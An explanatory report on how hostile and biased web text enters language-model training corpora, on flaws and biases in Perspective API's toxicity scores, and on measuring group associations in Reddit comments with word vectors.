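# Toxic and explicit bias in web-scraped text and its effect on AI models

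## How scraped text becomes training data and carries bias

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by processing a corpus, which is a very large collection of text. Most of the text in the largest corpora comes from the public web, including news stories, shop pages, blogs and manuals, but also forum threads and comment sections where people insult each other. Some of the insults target people for their ethnicity, religion, sex, sexuality or nationality. Researchers study whether models pick up this hostility from their training text, how to detect it, and whether cleaning the corpus or training the model further removes it. The same questions apply to image models, because many learn from pictures paired with captions copied from web pages.

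### Toxic text, hate speech and bias

Toxic text is text that readers would find rude, insulting or threatening, whether or not it targets a group. In practice, most studies call a text toxic when a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scores it above a threshold. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on online comments, with a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

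Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of the group they belong to. Explicit bias is an openly stated hostile or demeaning claim about a group. Implicit bias is a skewed association that no single sentence states and only statistics or indirect tests reveal. The table applies the terms to people from Ostley, an invented town.

| Invented post | Toxic? | Hate speech? | Explicit bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
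| Tells another user to shut up and calls them an idiot | Yes | No | No |
| Compares people from Ostley to vermin and wants them driven out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Politely advises landlords against tenants from Ostley, who "do not look after a place" | Probably not, by its score | Borderline | Yes |
| Reports that police arrested a man from Ostley | No | No | No |

The first post is toxic but not biased. The third is biased even though it contains no rude words. The fourth is harmless on its own, but if a corpus hardly ever mentions the town outside arrest reports, the corpus has an implicit bias that no individual text states.

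Classifiers handle clear cases better than ambiguous ones. Gehman and colleagues warned that toxicity detectors rely on swearwords and slurs, so they can miss subtle bias and wrongly flag harmless text that mentions a minority identity, such as a man saying that he is gay. Context also causes errors. In *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026), an expert on extremist speech read 30 documents that language models had flagged as extremist in an open training corpus. These included ten extremist documents, six with hate speech but no extremist narrative, and four news articles about extremism or terrorism, so a count based only on such flags will include some journalism.

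### From a forum thread to a corpus

Suppose someone posts on a cycling forum that their bicycle is missing, and another user replies that people from Ostley are all thieves. The reply is explicitly biased but contains no swearwords. Its path into a language model's training data begins when a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, downloads the page.

The crawler may well belong to Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose free archives of web pages are the main source for most open training corpora. Common Crawl releases a new archive about once a month. It reported that the November 2026 archive contained 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content.

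Few developers publish every step they take to turn scraped text into training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl archives, which held 252.6 billion documents.

An extraction program first separates the thread's text from menus, advertisements and other clutter, and it can lose the reply by accident. In *WCXB*, Foley (2026) compared 13 such programs on about 1,500 pages and scored how closely the words each kept matched the true main text, with 1 as a perfect match. Trafilatura scored 0.92 on articles but only 0.58 on forum pages. Resiliparse, which Ettinger and colleagues used, scored 0.87 on articles and 0.76 on forum pages. Some programs treat any page element with a comment-related label as clutter, even though comments are the main content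 of a forum page. Two developers who start from the same archive can therefore end up with quite different amounts of forum text before either makes any decision about abuse.

Developers then apply rules that discard whole pages. The Olmo 3 developers removed pages from a list of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases, and pages not in English. This cut the pool by 84.6 percent, to 38.8 billion documents. The Ostley reply would pass these rules because the thread is ordinary English on an ordinary site. Other developers also check content. The pipeline in *AICC* (2025) uses lists of banned addresses and keywords, and the one in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) uses a toxicity filter. A keyword list would not stop the reply either, because no sensible list bans the word "thieves".

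Deduplication reduces copied abuse but leaves most of the abuse that many people repeat in their own posts. Ettinger and colleagues removed exact duplicates, which left 12.8 billion documents, and then near-duplicates, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, they cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from the remaining pages. If three sites mirror the cycling forum, the corpus keeps one copy of the thread. But a stock phrase about Ostley thieves that hundreds of people typed in separate threads mostly stays, because each instance is far shorter than 500 bytes.

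Developers then decide how much of each kind of page to use. A second classifier ranks pages by quality, and developers drop the lowest-ranked pages and may repeat the highest-ranked ones several times. The share of comments in the resulting data depends on how quality is defined. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus by format and found that comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3 percent of it. A quality filter that favours educational pages reduced that share to 4.4 percent, while one that favours text resembling chatbot conversations raised it to 12.4 percent. The 8.3 percent probably understates the amount of comment text, because each page received only one label, so a long article with a few replies underneath counts as an article.

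Common Crawl pages supplied 76 percent of the 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix.

Training corpora include comments from many kinds of site. Reddit is a large collection of forums where users vote posts up or down, and 4chan is a lightly moderated board for anonymous posts. News sites host replies under their stories, and Wikipedia has talk pages where editors argue about what an article should say. Some of this text is used indirectly. In a later stage of base training, for example, Ettinger and colleagues also used 5.9 billion tokens of synthetic question-and-answer text made from Reddit material. Image captions usually come from alt text, the written description that a page's author attaches to a picture. Alt text isn't written as a comment, but it can be just as hostile.

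### A low rate and a strong association

The overall share of abusive text in a corpus reveals little about how any one group is portrayed in it. In an invented corpus of one million sentences, 2,000, or 0.2 percent, are abusive. Only 1,000 sentences mention people from Ostley, but 100 of those, or 10 percent, are abusive. Deleting those 100 sentences would lower the overall rate only from 0.20 to 0.19 percent.

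Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, puts a number on the association. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Let x be "the sentence is abusive" and y be "the sentence mentions people from Ostley". Then P(x) is 0.002 and P(y) is 0.001. If the two were independent, they would occur together in 0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002 of sentences, or two in the million. They actually occur together in 100, so P(x, y) is 0.0001. The ratio is 50, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, about 3.9. A PMI of zero would mean no association, and a negative value would mean that the two occur together less often than if they were independent. If only two of the 2,000 abusive sentences mentioned people from Ostley, the overall rate of abuse would still be 0.2 percent, but the PMI would be zero.

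Wettig and colleagues used a normalised version, which divides PMI by log(1/P(x, y)) so that the score is 1 when x and y always occur together. Here the score is 3.9 / 9.2, or about 0.42.

PMI is easy to overinterpret when a group is rarely mentioned. If there were only ten sentences about Ostley and one was abusive, PMI would again be 3.9, but that value would depend on a single sentence. Also, a classifier usually counts the abusive sentences. If it flags harmless sentences because they name the group, an error Gehman and colleagues warned about, PMI rises even when the text contains no hostility.

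### What next-word prediction learns

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, turns these frequencies into behaviour. The model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of that probability, and its average over the data is the cross-entropy, H(p, q), where p stands for the distribution of the data and q for the model's. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard way to split it:

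H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

The first term depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the model with the lowest penalty gives each continuation exactly the probability it has in the training text. This holds for each opening separately, because any distribution over whole texts also fixes one over the completions of each opening, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes.

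Suppose a sentence in the invented corpus opens by mentioning people from Ostley and can continue in an abusive or harmless way. In the data, 10 percent of the continuations are abusive. A model that gives abuse a 10 percent probability receives an average penalty of 0.33, while one that uses the corpus-wide rate of 0.2 percent receives 0.62, so training pushes the model towards 10 percent. The training objective does not account for whether a claim is true or decent.

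Real models only approximate this. Most long openings occur once in a corpus or never, so a model must generalise from similar ones, and what it predicts about Ostley may partly reflect text about other towns. Kalai and colleagues point out that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data. Small errors can also build up as a model generates a long text, so the frequency argument is safest for the next few words. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding* restates a result that, in the worst case, a low cross-entropy gives little control over long generations.

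The argument also concerns base models, which have been pretrained but not yet post-trained. A base model continues text, and post-training makes it behave like an assistant. For Olmo 3, post-training consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Commercial chatbots also learn to refuse or avoid abuse at this stage. Kalai and colleagues observe that post-training can move a model away from the frequencies of its corpus, since training no longer minimises cross-entropy alone. Post-training is also faster. It took about nine days for the larger Olmo 3 model, compared with about 47 for training the base model, which gives developers a practical reason to correct a fault afterwards and leave the corpus as it is.

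### Where researchers measure bias

A researcher who suspects a bias against Ostley can look for it in the corpus, in the model's internal representations or in its output. In the corpus, the researcher counts word occurrences, as with PMI. Inside the model, the researcher examines the numbers that represent words and sentences. A word vector, for instance, is a list of numbers that represents a word based on the words that appear near it, and the researcher can check whether the vector for Ostley is closer to the vector for "thief" than those for other towns are. To examine output, the researcher gives the model questions or the start of a text and judges its responses, or tests an application built on the model.

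A model's biases may differ from those measured in its corpus. Filtering or repeating text after the measurement may change how often a pattern appears in training, and a small model may not learn a rare pattern at all.

Bias in a model's representations also may not predict bias in its behaviour. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020) compared a common test of bias in word vectors with the bias of applications that used those vectors, such as a higher rate of missed cases for one gender. The vectors ranged from debiased to deliberately over-biased. According to the summary in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), the two measures usually did not correlate. This may be partly because the tests do not always measure the same bias. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic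 Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) adds that noisy test data and the settings for text generation can distort the result. Much like the earlier study, it advises against assuming that a fairer language model will fix the systems built on it, and recommends a measure as close as possible to the actual use.

Inferring what a model learned from its corpus by looking at its output is also risky. A chatbot with clean answers may have kept the association and learned not to express it. If a chatbot does insult people from Ostley, the cause could be the pretraining corpus, a prompt that invited the insult, or a bad set of fine-tuning examples. The most direct test of cause is to train two models on corpora that differ only in the suspect text. *AICC* uses a similar design for a different question. Its developers ran two extraction programs on the same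 crawl and applied identical filters to both results, so that they could trace any difference between the trained models to extraction. The same design works for abusive text, but it requires a separate training run for each version of the corpus.

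## Perspective API: a toxicity score learned from online comments

Perspective API is a free online service that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections. Researchers soon used it to measure abuse in online discussions, training corpora and the output of language models. Perspective itself picked up biases from the online comments Jigsaw used to build it.

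Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that will probably make someone leave a discussion. Perspective also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, and it covers 18 languages. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that more than 1,000 partners have used Perspective, with almost two billion uses a day in total. One partner, The New York Times, was able to triple the number of articles open to comments.

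### How Jigsaw built the classifier

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw gathered comments from Wikipedia talk pages and from other sources that it has not made public. At least ten paid online workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw combined each comment's ratings into one label and trained a classifier to predict that label from the text.

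Early versions counted words. A later version replaced each word with a vector already learned from a very large body of other text, then passed the vectors to a neural network. The classifier could therefore pick up associations from both the rated comments and the text used to learn the vectors.

The New York Times shared 16 million comments from its moderation archive, which went back to 2007. Jigsaw used them to train a separate set of models, including one that predicts whether a Times moderator would reject a comment. It did not use them for the main toxicity score. Le Monde and El País supplied some of the data for other languages.

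Jigsaw also published datasets that other researchers used to train and test their own classifiers. Jigsaw's *Research* lists a dataset of about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, which 5,000 crowd workers rated. It also lists Civil Comments, a dataset of about two million comments from a commenting platform that closed in 2017, labeled for toxicity and mentions of identities such as religion or sexual orientation. Almost 9,000 people rated these comments, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*.

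### What a score of 0.9 means

Perspective's score, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely a reader is to find the text toxic. Rieder and Skop stress that it does not measure how severe the toxicity is. According to documentation quoted in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 for a comment that calls someone an idiot would mean that eight out of ten people would find it toxic.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, dispute that reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, but toxic comments are a minority on most sites. On the balanced dataset, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that a comment is toxic. On a site where only one comment in ten is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of even, so the same score corresponds to a 50 percent chance.

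*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* compared the scores with people's judgments and found that only 50 percent of participants agreed when Perspective rated content 90 percent likely to be toxic. This matches the calculation above only by coincidence, because readers also disagree with one another. With other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for participants who identified as LGBTQ+ as for those who did not, so a single score cannot represent both groups.

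Some studies also use a threshold of 0.5 for counting text as toxic and others use 0.7, often without reporting it, so two studies can find different amounts of toxic text in the same corpus.

### How a group's name came to signal abuse

Within months of the launch, users noticed that some plain statements of identity received high scores. Fortune (2017) reported that Jigsaw's tools rated "I am a gay black woman" as toxic but gave "I am a man" a very low score.

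In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw traced this error to the training data. They studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. The table applies those rates to 100,000 comments and assumes that 9.6 percent are toxic, as in the researchers' test sample.

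| Comments containing the word | Toxic | Harmless | Share that is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 288 | 212 | 58% |
| After adding 2,500 neutral texts | 288 | 2,712 | 9.6% |

In the original data, 58 percent of comments with the word are toxic, compared with about 9 percent of comments without it. The PMI between the word and toxicity is the logarithm of 3/0.5, or about 1.8. Training therefore favours a classifier that treats the word itself as a sign of abuse, because that prediction is right more often than not. The classifier has only 212 harmless examples from which to learn that the surrounding words matter. The added texts bring the PMI close to zero, so the word no longer helps to predict the label and the classifier has to rely on the rest of the comment.

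This happened because the data had too few harmless comments that named a race, religion or gender. More careful rating would not have prevented it. Jigsaw had already checked the labels, and Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that they were correct and that most comments in the data naming these groups were toxic. The imbalance varied by group. "Homosexual" appeared in 0.8 percent of toxic comments and 0.2 percent of all comments, but "atheist" was about equally common in both.

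Dixon and colleagues tested the remedy by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. They assumed article text was harmless, and raters confirmed this for 99.5 percent of a sample of 1,000. Toxic comments tend to be short, so they balanced the data separately for each range of comment lengths. Otherwise the classifier might still have associated the word with abuse in short comments.

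They compared the original classifier with one trained on the balanced data and with a control, which received the same number of randomly chosen article passages. They trained each version ten times. The test consisted of 77,000 artificial sentences that put a range of identity terms into the same harmless and abusive phrases. For each term t, the researchers measured the false positive rate, FPR_t, which is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flags. They then added up the distances from the overall rate:

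Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

A classifier that treated every term alike would score zero. Balancing the data reduced the total by 29 percent, while the random passages raised it by 5 percent. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed.

This is good evidence that the imbalance caused the bias, because the classifiers had the same design and the control rules out the effect of simply having more data. But the remedy left most of the gap in place and depended on a list of terms that the researchers had chosen by hand. Artificial sentences are also simpler than real comments, which is one reason *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced a large test set of real comments labeled with the identities they mention.

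Perspective's scores also varied by language. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* describes a test with a polite sentence in which a man offers his story "as a gay man". Perspective gave it a 30 percent likelihood of being toxic in English, 71 percent in German and 5 percent in French. AlgorithmWatch thought the probable reason was that the training data differed between languages.

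### Dialect and the people who label it

Identity-term bias can arise even when the labels are accurate. Bias against a dialect can also arise if raters misread harmless speech and label it offensive.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports Perspective's scores for two versions of a remark about having seen a man the day before. The plain version scored 6 percent. The other scored 95 percent. It was written in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them, and used a mild swearword without hostility.

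The researchers then examined two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. Tweets that resembled African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The first flagged 46 percent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in white-aligned English (English typical of white users). The second flagged 26 percent and 4.5 percent of non-abusive tweets in the two groups, respectively, as abusive. A flag counts as an error here only if human raters labelled the tweet harmless, so these rates may understate the problem if raters had already mislabelled harmless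 tweets.

Estimating dialect from vocabulary is uncertain, so Sap and colleagues also used tweets from people who had reported their own race. The first classifier labelled tweets by African American authors as offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern across five Twitter datasets. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each dataset and ran the classifiers on repeated samples from two groups of tweets: 1.1 million by users whose language was typical of Black Americans and 14.5 million by users whose language was typical of white Americans. One classifier labelled 17 percent of the first group as offensive and 6.5 percent of the second. Across all five classifiers, nine of the eleven negative labels were applied more often to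 the first group. The two exceptions were labels for racism, which the classifiers rarely used.

Different rates of swearing could explain part of this, so Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets that shared a particular word. Among tweets with a form of a racial slur that many Black speakers use casually, most gaps narrowed, and two classifiers labelled white-aligned tweets as hate speech slightly more often than Black-aligned ones. But among tweets with a common sexist insult, one classifier still labelled Black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones. The study had no independent labels for abuse or for the tweeters' race, so it does not show exactly how much of each gap is error.

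Sap and colleagues also ran Perspective on the tweets in December 2018. Its scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections. In random tweets, the correlation was only 0.06 with the dialect and 0.04 with having an African American author. Dialect probably affects scores less in everyday text than the labelled collections suggest, because researchers found many of those tweets by searching for offensive words.

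Researchers have tried to correct the labels. Sap and colleagues asked three separate groups of crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race. The first group judged that 42.5 percent of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1 percent for the group shown the dialect and 30.1 percent for the group shown the likely race. The experiment shows that instructions affect labels, although about three quarters of the workers were white and some may have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced.

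Choosing different raters did not remove the bias either. One of the five datasets Davidson and colleagues used contained tweets labelled by feminist and anti-racist activists, including nearly 2,900 relabelled from an earlier dataset. The classifier trained on it still flagged tweets in the first group as sexist about twice as often. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI also found that classifiers trained with methods meant to reduce bias still flagged too much text by Black authors, VentureBeat reported.

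### Why results changed when the text did not

These faults spread because so many researchers used Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers, to study online discussions in 50 and to filter training data in 29. They compared it with other classifiers in another 83 and examined its weaknesses in 18.

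Some of these studies drew conclusions about hate speech or political incivility that the score could not support, because it measures toxicity. On tweets from the US Congress, for instance, Perspective's F1 score against human judgments of incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Even the definition of toxicity is uncertain. It is based on the assumption that toxic comments make people leave, but Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. The public definition also requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, while the instructions allowed raters to label a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it might drive someone away.

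Jigsaw also retrained the classifier from time to time without announcing every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues had scored in 2020. The number of openings that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

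The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 language models partly by the toxicity of their output. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output in April 2023, 13 models received a different result and 24 changed rank, at least 11 of them only because other models' results changed. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place.

Retraining Perspective can also make a new safety method look better than it is. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of one method for reducing toxicity only months after its publication, its average worst-case score fell from 33.2 to 23.6 percent. A researcher who compared a new method with the published figure could mistake a change in Perspective for an improvement in the method. Some of the retraining probably did make the scores fairer, but if Perspective and the model both change, researchers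 can't tell how much each contributed to a lower score.

### One tool to filter, train and grade

In an interview with Tech Brew (2023), Jigsaw described protecting generative models as a new use for Perspective, which it had built to help people moderate and talk to each other. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this use became circular because researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, remove toxic text from corpora and then grade the resulting models.

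If a developer removes every page that Perspective scores as toxic, a harmless thread in African American English may disappear, so the model learns less from that kind of writing. The polite advice to landlords about tenants from Ostley probably stays. If the developer then uses Perspective to test the finished model, the model passes partly because the filter and the test make the same mistakes. Output that repeats the advice about Ostley again receives a low toxicity score, and the test doesn't show that the model handles the dialect poorly.

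The argument about circularity is sound, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Hartmann and colleagues based it on how published studies used the tool and did not measure how much bias the circularity adds to a model. Measuring that would take separate training runs and an independent test, such as human judgments.

### The closure and the replacements

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective API will run until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and its own mission is moving to new challenges. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service.

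After that date, researchers will not be able to score new text with Perspective or rerun it to check old results. To preserve a record of its scores, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and published the results. Researchers can compare future classifiers with these archived scores, but cannot use them to determine which earlier version of Perspective produced a published score.

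Researchers already use several alternatives, and Hartmann and colleagues find problems with each:

- Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent, and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities.
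- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories. OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name, which could repeat the problem of unannounced retraining.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that developers can download and run themselves. Users supply a written policy that defines what to flag, so results depend on the wording of that policy.

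Researchers can also give a general-purpose language model a definition and a piece of text, and ask whether the text fits the definition. Unlike Perspective, the model can take into account who is speaking and what came before, which could help it distinguish a reclaimed word from an attack. But a different prompt or model version may give a different answer, so Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to publish their prompts and settings.

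Website operators are making the same change. On the support forum of Discourse, a program for running online communities, users of its Perspective plug-in were advised to switch to AI-based moderation. One user objected that Gemini Flash 2.0, a Google model, was no longer good enough for their community, and was told to try a newer version.

In a 2025 study cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective detected hate speech very poorly in a representative sample of one day's tweets, but it still did better than academic classifiers. Language models make errors too, and Nikolaev and Mattheis found news articles among the texts they had flagged as extremist. Neither result shows whether language models judge toxicity fairly across groups and dialects.

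Running a large model over a whole corpus is expensive, so developers may train a smaller classifier to copy its judgments. Jigsaw lists research showing that such copies often perform worse in ways that don't show up in overall results, especially through identity-based bias. Researchers can check for this bias as Dixon and colleagues did, by changing only the group's name in a sentence and comparing the scores.

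Hartmann and colleagues did not test the replacements themselves. They also warn against reading the long list of Perspective's faults as proof that it was worse than its closed competitors. Jigsaw published training data and its own bias tests, which gave outsiders much more to examine.

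## Reddit comments: group associations in word vectors and fine-tuned models

A toxicity classifier such as Perspective scores one comment at a time, so it cannot show which ideas a community habitually connects with a group, especially if members do so politely or in their own slang. To find these connections on Reddit, some researchers turn a community's comments into word vectors and measure how close the vectors are to each other. Others fine-tune a language model on the comments and examine the text it generates about different groups.

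Reddit suits this work because each of its forums, called subreddits, has its own topic, moderators and vocabulary. Many researchers get the comments from Pushshift, an archive described in *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020). The archive held 651,778,198 posts and 5,601,331,385 comments from 2,888,885 subreddits, covering June 2005 to April 2019. Each record includes the comment's text, author, subreddit and score, so researchers can extract everything one community wrote. Reddit changed outside access to its data in 2023, but archived copies remain in use. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) describes a copy that covers the top 20,000 subreddits up to December 2022 and a newer one that covers 40,000.

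### Word vectors and cosine similarity

Training gives similar vectors, usually of 200 or 300 numbers, to words that have similar neighbours. "Thief" and "burglar" get similar vectors even if they rarely appear in the same sentence, because both appear near words such as "stole" and "police". Vectors can so capture indirect associations that a simple co-occurrence measure such as PMI would miss.

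Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. The fraction equals 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

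*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures bias in word vectors. It adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists use people's reaction times to measure how strongly they associate two ideas. WEAT uses the cosine similarity between word vectors instead of reaction time.

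The test needs two lists of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as words for career and family. The association of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where the means run over all the words a in A and b in B. The effect size compares the two target lists:

d = [mean s(x, A, B) − mean s(y, A, B)] / standard deviation of s over all target words

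To check whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers pool the target words, split them into two equal lists in every possible way, and count how often a split gives a larger difference than the original lists. Eight male and eight female names can be split in 12,870 ways.

Caliskan and colleagues applied WEAT to vectors that other researchers had trained on 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81 (the maximum is 2). The corresponding test on people gave 0.72, but the two figures aren't comparable because WEAT's "subjects" are words. The vectors also placed European American names closer to pleasant words than African American names. A program that used them to rate film reviews could therefore score a sentence lower just because a character's name had changed.

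Some associations in the vectors accurately described the world. Across 50 occupations, a job title's closeness to female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that job in US labour statistics. An association can therefore reflect a stereotype, a fact or both. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) adds that a WEAT result mixes explicit and implicit bias. A hundred open insults may affect a vector in much the same way as a hundred crime reports.

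Effect sizes also need careful interpretation. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that a large effect size may be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed.

### How to score one community's vocabulary

WEAT can only find biases that a researcher has thought to look for. This is a problem on r/TheRedPill, a subreddit about "sexual strategy" whose members believe that society disadvantages men in favour of women, because the standard word lists have little to do with what members discuss. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues ran WEAT on its comments in *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (2020). They found the usual link between men and career and between women and family (p = 0.013), but no significant link between men and science or maths,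 or between women and the arts.

They therefore designed a method that starts with only the words for the two groups:

1. Train word vectors on all the comments from one subreddit. They used vectors of 200 numbers and a window of four words, and ignored words that occurred fewer than ten times.
2. Average the vectors of the words for each group, such as "she", "her" and "sister" for women. This gives one central vector per group, c₁ and c₂.
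3. Score every adjective w in the vocabulary with Bias(w) = cos(w, c₁) − cos(w, c₂).
4. Rank the adjectives and keep the highest-scoring ones for each group.
5. Sort these into clusters of words with similar vectors. With the usual setting, 300 words form 45 clusters.
6. Label each cluster by topic with an automatic dictionary, and use another program to rate how positive or negative its words are, from −1 to 1.

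Suppose a forum discusses two invented towns, Ostley and Carwick, and each word's vector has only two numbers. "Ostley" is (2, 4) and "Ostleyans" is (4, 4), so the Ostley average is (3, 4). The Carwick average is (4, 3). Both averages have a length of 5. If "thieving" is (0, 2), its cosine similarity to the Ostley average is (0 × 3 + 2 × 4) / (2 × 5) = 0.8.

| Word | Vector | Similarity to Ostley | Similarity to Carwick | Bias towards Ostley |
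|---|---|---|---|---|
| thieving | (0, 2) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| friendly | (2, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| local | (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

"Local" is the closest word to both towns but has no bias, because the score measures only how much closer a word is to one town than to the other. For the same reason, if a community insulted both towns equally, its insults would score near zero.

### Gender, religion and ethnicity in four subreddits

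Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to four subreddits, using comments from Pushshift.

| Subreddit | Groups compared | Comments | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/TheRedPill | Women and men | 2,844,130 | 106,161 |
| r/dating_advice | Women and men | 1,360,397 | 158,758 |
| r/atheism | Islam and Christianity | 8,668,991 | 699,994 |
| r/The_Donald | White surnames and Hispanic, Asian or Russian ones | 13,142,696 | 240,666 |

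On r/TheRedPill, adjectives biased towards women included "casual" (0.224) and "flirtatious" (0.205), while those biased towards men included "visionary" (0.265) and "tactician" (0.229). The most common cluster labels for women were anatomy, intimate relationships and judgements of appearance, which ranked 25th, 30th and 40th for men. Power was the top label for men and ranked 61st for women.

The biases on r/dating_advice, which bans sexist remarks, were weaker and in a different direction. Clusters for men contained words such as "unreliable", "arrogant" and "abusive", and the researchers concluded that the community was slightly biased against men. But people asking for advice about an abusive boyfriend would produce the same cluster even if they had no view about men in general.

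The top labels for Islam on r/atheism included crime and violence, with words such as "uncivilized" and "terroristic". Words linked to Christianity were mostly neutral, such as "Presbyterian" and "eternal". Ferrer and colleagues called these results more suggestive than conclusive, because a forum that discusses religions may use their vocabulary in unusual ways.

Surnames stood in for ethnicity in the analysis of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. "Undocumented" and "illegal" were among the adjectives most biased towards Hispanic names, and "honorable" was among those most biased towards white names. The average sentiment of the words was −0.043 for Hispanic names and 0.002 for white names, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). The differences for Asian and Russian names were not significant.

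To validate the method, Ferrer and colleagues ran it on widely used word vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News, where earlier studies had already found gender bias. The method recovered some of the known patterns. Career labels applied to 38 clusters for men and 24 for women, while family labels applied to 19 for men and 38 for women. The evidence was much weaker for science and maths, with one cluster for men and none for women. The most common labels also included clothing for women and warfare for men, which the earlier studies had not tested for.

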